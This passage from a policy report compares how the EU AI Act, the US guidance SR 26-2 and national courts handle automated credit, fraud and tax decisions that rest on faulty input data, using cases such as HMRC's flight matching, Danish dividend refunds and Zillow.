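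The global banks were supposed to meet the principles by January 2016, but in November 2023 the committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it had assessed complied fully with all of them. No principle had been fully implemented by every bank. Old and fragmented computer systems were among the main causes. If the world's largest banks cannot reliably add up their own risks after ten years, a general duty to keep input data correct would probably take a long time to have much effect.

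Even full compliance with the principles would do little for an individual borrower. They are meant to give managers a correct picture of the bank's total exposure, and a missing $10,000 on one card makes no visible difference to that total.

### Both texts applied to the cases

The entries in the second column of the table apply if the system operates in the EU after December 2027. The third column shows whether SR 26-2 would cover the organisation and its system.

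| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by SR 26-2? | Does a duty or recommendation address the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores with a date error | Yes, if a trained model computes them | Yes, when a large bank uses them | Yes: resilience to faults; monitoring of vendors |
| Loan models given false incomes | Yes | Yes, at a large bank | Partly: neither clearly requires proof of income |
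| Fraud models that learn from missed frauds | No, fraud exception | Yes, at a large bank | Partly: general monitoring |
| HMRC's flight matching | No, fixed rule | No, not a bank | No |
| Danish dividend tax refunds | No, a clerk decided and tax is not listed | No, not a bank | No |
| French pool detection | No, tax is not listed | No, not a bank | No |
| Zillow's house prices | No, not a listed use | No, not a bank | No |
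| Trading agents that read news | No, not a listed use | No, agentic AI | No |
| Language models that read invoices | No, not a listed use | No, generative AI | No |

Even for the Equifax error, where both texts apply, they offer weak protection. Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience but does not name a test for it, such as re-scoring reference files. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a vendor model's output with real outcomes, but borrowers default too late for this to reveal such a short-lived error. The bureau's duty of accuracy under US credit-reporting law addresses the fault more directly.

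Zillow is an odd omission, because the regulators' advice to limit a model's use until someone has validated it is almost exactly what the company needed. SR 26-2 did not exist in 2021. SR 11-7 did, but it was addressed to banks.

There are good reasons to exclude fixed rules from the AI Act, since they are easier to audit and a law covering all of them would apply to most spreadsheets. But an audit helps only if the authority acts on what it finds, and both HMRC and the Danish tax authority relied on data whose limits they knew. An institution could also avoid the Act by replacing a learned model with a written scorecard that uses the same faulty records.

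Duties on input data would be better based on the effect of the decision. Any system that can stop a family's income would then need a second source of data, whether or not it uses machine learning. This would burden small authorities with simple programs, though checking a payroll record costs far less than documenting a neural network. EU data protection law already comes close to this, since it requires personal data to be accurate regardless of the software that uses them.

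### Explanations and proposals for British taxpayers

People can challenge a wrong decision only if they learn what it was based on. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. This right would cover a refused borrower but, on Parona's reading, not someone wrongly accused of tax fraud. Data protection law gives further rights against decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

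*Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024) recommends either a tax-specific law or an enforceable HMRC AI Charter for Britain, because the government's existing AI codes are not binding and give taxpayers no enforceable rights. Nathwani thinks the government might prefer the charter. HMRC would have to tell taxpayers when AI contributes to a decision that directly affects them and explain the reasons for the result. It would also have to test systems before use, continue testing alongside live use for a transition period, and audit them every year.

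Nathwani points out that an official who explains a model's decision afterwards may only be guessing at its reasoning. When the input is wrong, the reasoning is often less useful than the data. A mother who reads "we have no record of your return from Portugal in October 2023" can reply that she never went, without knowing how the software works. An explanation should therefore list the facts the system used and where each came from. In the Equifax case, it would also have had to list the computed attributes, because the credit report itself was correct.

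The proposals focus on AI that makes decisions involving judgement, so they would probably not have applied to the child benefit matching. Their data principles also mainly cover training data. Extending the rights to notice and explanation to fixed rules would be fairly easy, because HMRC can state a written rule much more reliably than it can explain a model.

### What a court would do about a wrong tax bill

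Zußner and Wang and their co-authors consider an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin. Software trained on past records flags her for a suspicious change of income, and the tax authority demands more tax and a penalty. She says her income has not changed, and the authority cannot explain its decision. These are the likely outcomes in six of the 11 jurisdictions:

| Country | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Austria | The court establishes the facts and decides the case itself |
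| Germany | The court establishes the facts and sets the correct tax |
| France | The court cancels the demand, but the program's source code stays secret |
| Netherlands | The court annuls the decision and may order a new one with proper reasons |
| United Kingdom | The court quashes the decision, and the authority must decide again |
| United States | An official reviews the decision; a fresh look by a court is unlikely |

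The American answer seems too pessimistic. If the taxpayer petitions in time, the US Tax Court normally decides a disputed tax bill afresh on the evidence before it.

Mrs Lupin's case is easier than most real ones because the authority admits that it has no explanation. HMRC's explanation was that its records showed a flight out and no flight back. A court that asks only whether the authority gave intelligible reasons could accept that. Even if the court quashed the decision for poor reasons, the authority could issue a better-written one based on the same false record. Courts that investigate the facts themselves, as in Austria and Germany, offer better protection against bad data. Germany goes further when the authority alleges fraud, because the software's flag then has no value as evidence.

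Two rules in the study deal directly with the input. Chinese law requires officials to check that records from electronic monitoring equipment are true, clear, complete and accurate before using them to impose a penalty. Wang argues that the same should apply to software that detects tax fraud. Estonian law allows payment orders to be automated only if software can verify that the conditions for an order are met. The Estonian rule would have prevented automatic payment of the Danish refunds, because nothing in the papers allowed a program to verify who owned the shares. Such a rule would also make many automated procedures slower or impossible, which is a real drawback for small claims.

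An appeal also comes late for someone who has already lost her income. In the Netherlands, a taxpayer must object to the authority before appealing, and the authority has to reconsider the whole decision. According to Dutch studies, this stage is valuable because a series of similar objections can reveal an error in a system that makes many decisions. HMRC received a comparable signal from parents' telephone calls but was slow to use it.

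When a taxpayer wins an appeal, the court cancels the tax bill, but the false record that caused it may remain in another department's database and lead to another wrong bill. French law lets taxpayers ask the tax authority or the data protection regulator to correct information held in the anti-fraud system. A correction to a false travel record would also have to reach the department that supplied the record.
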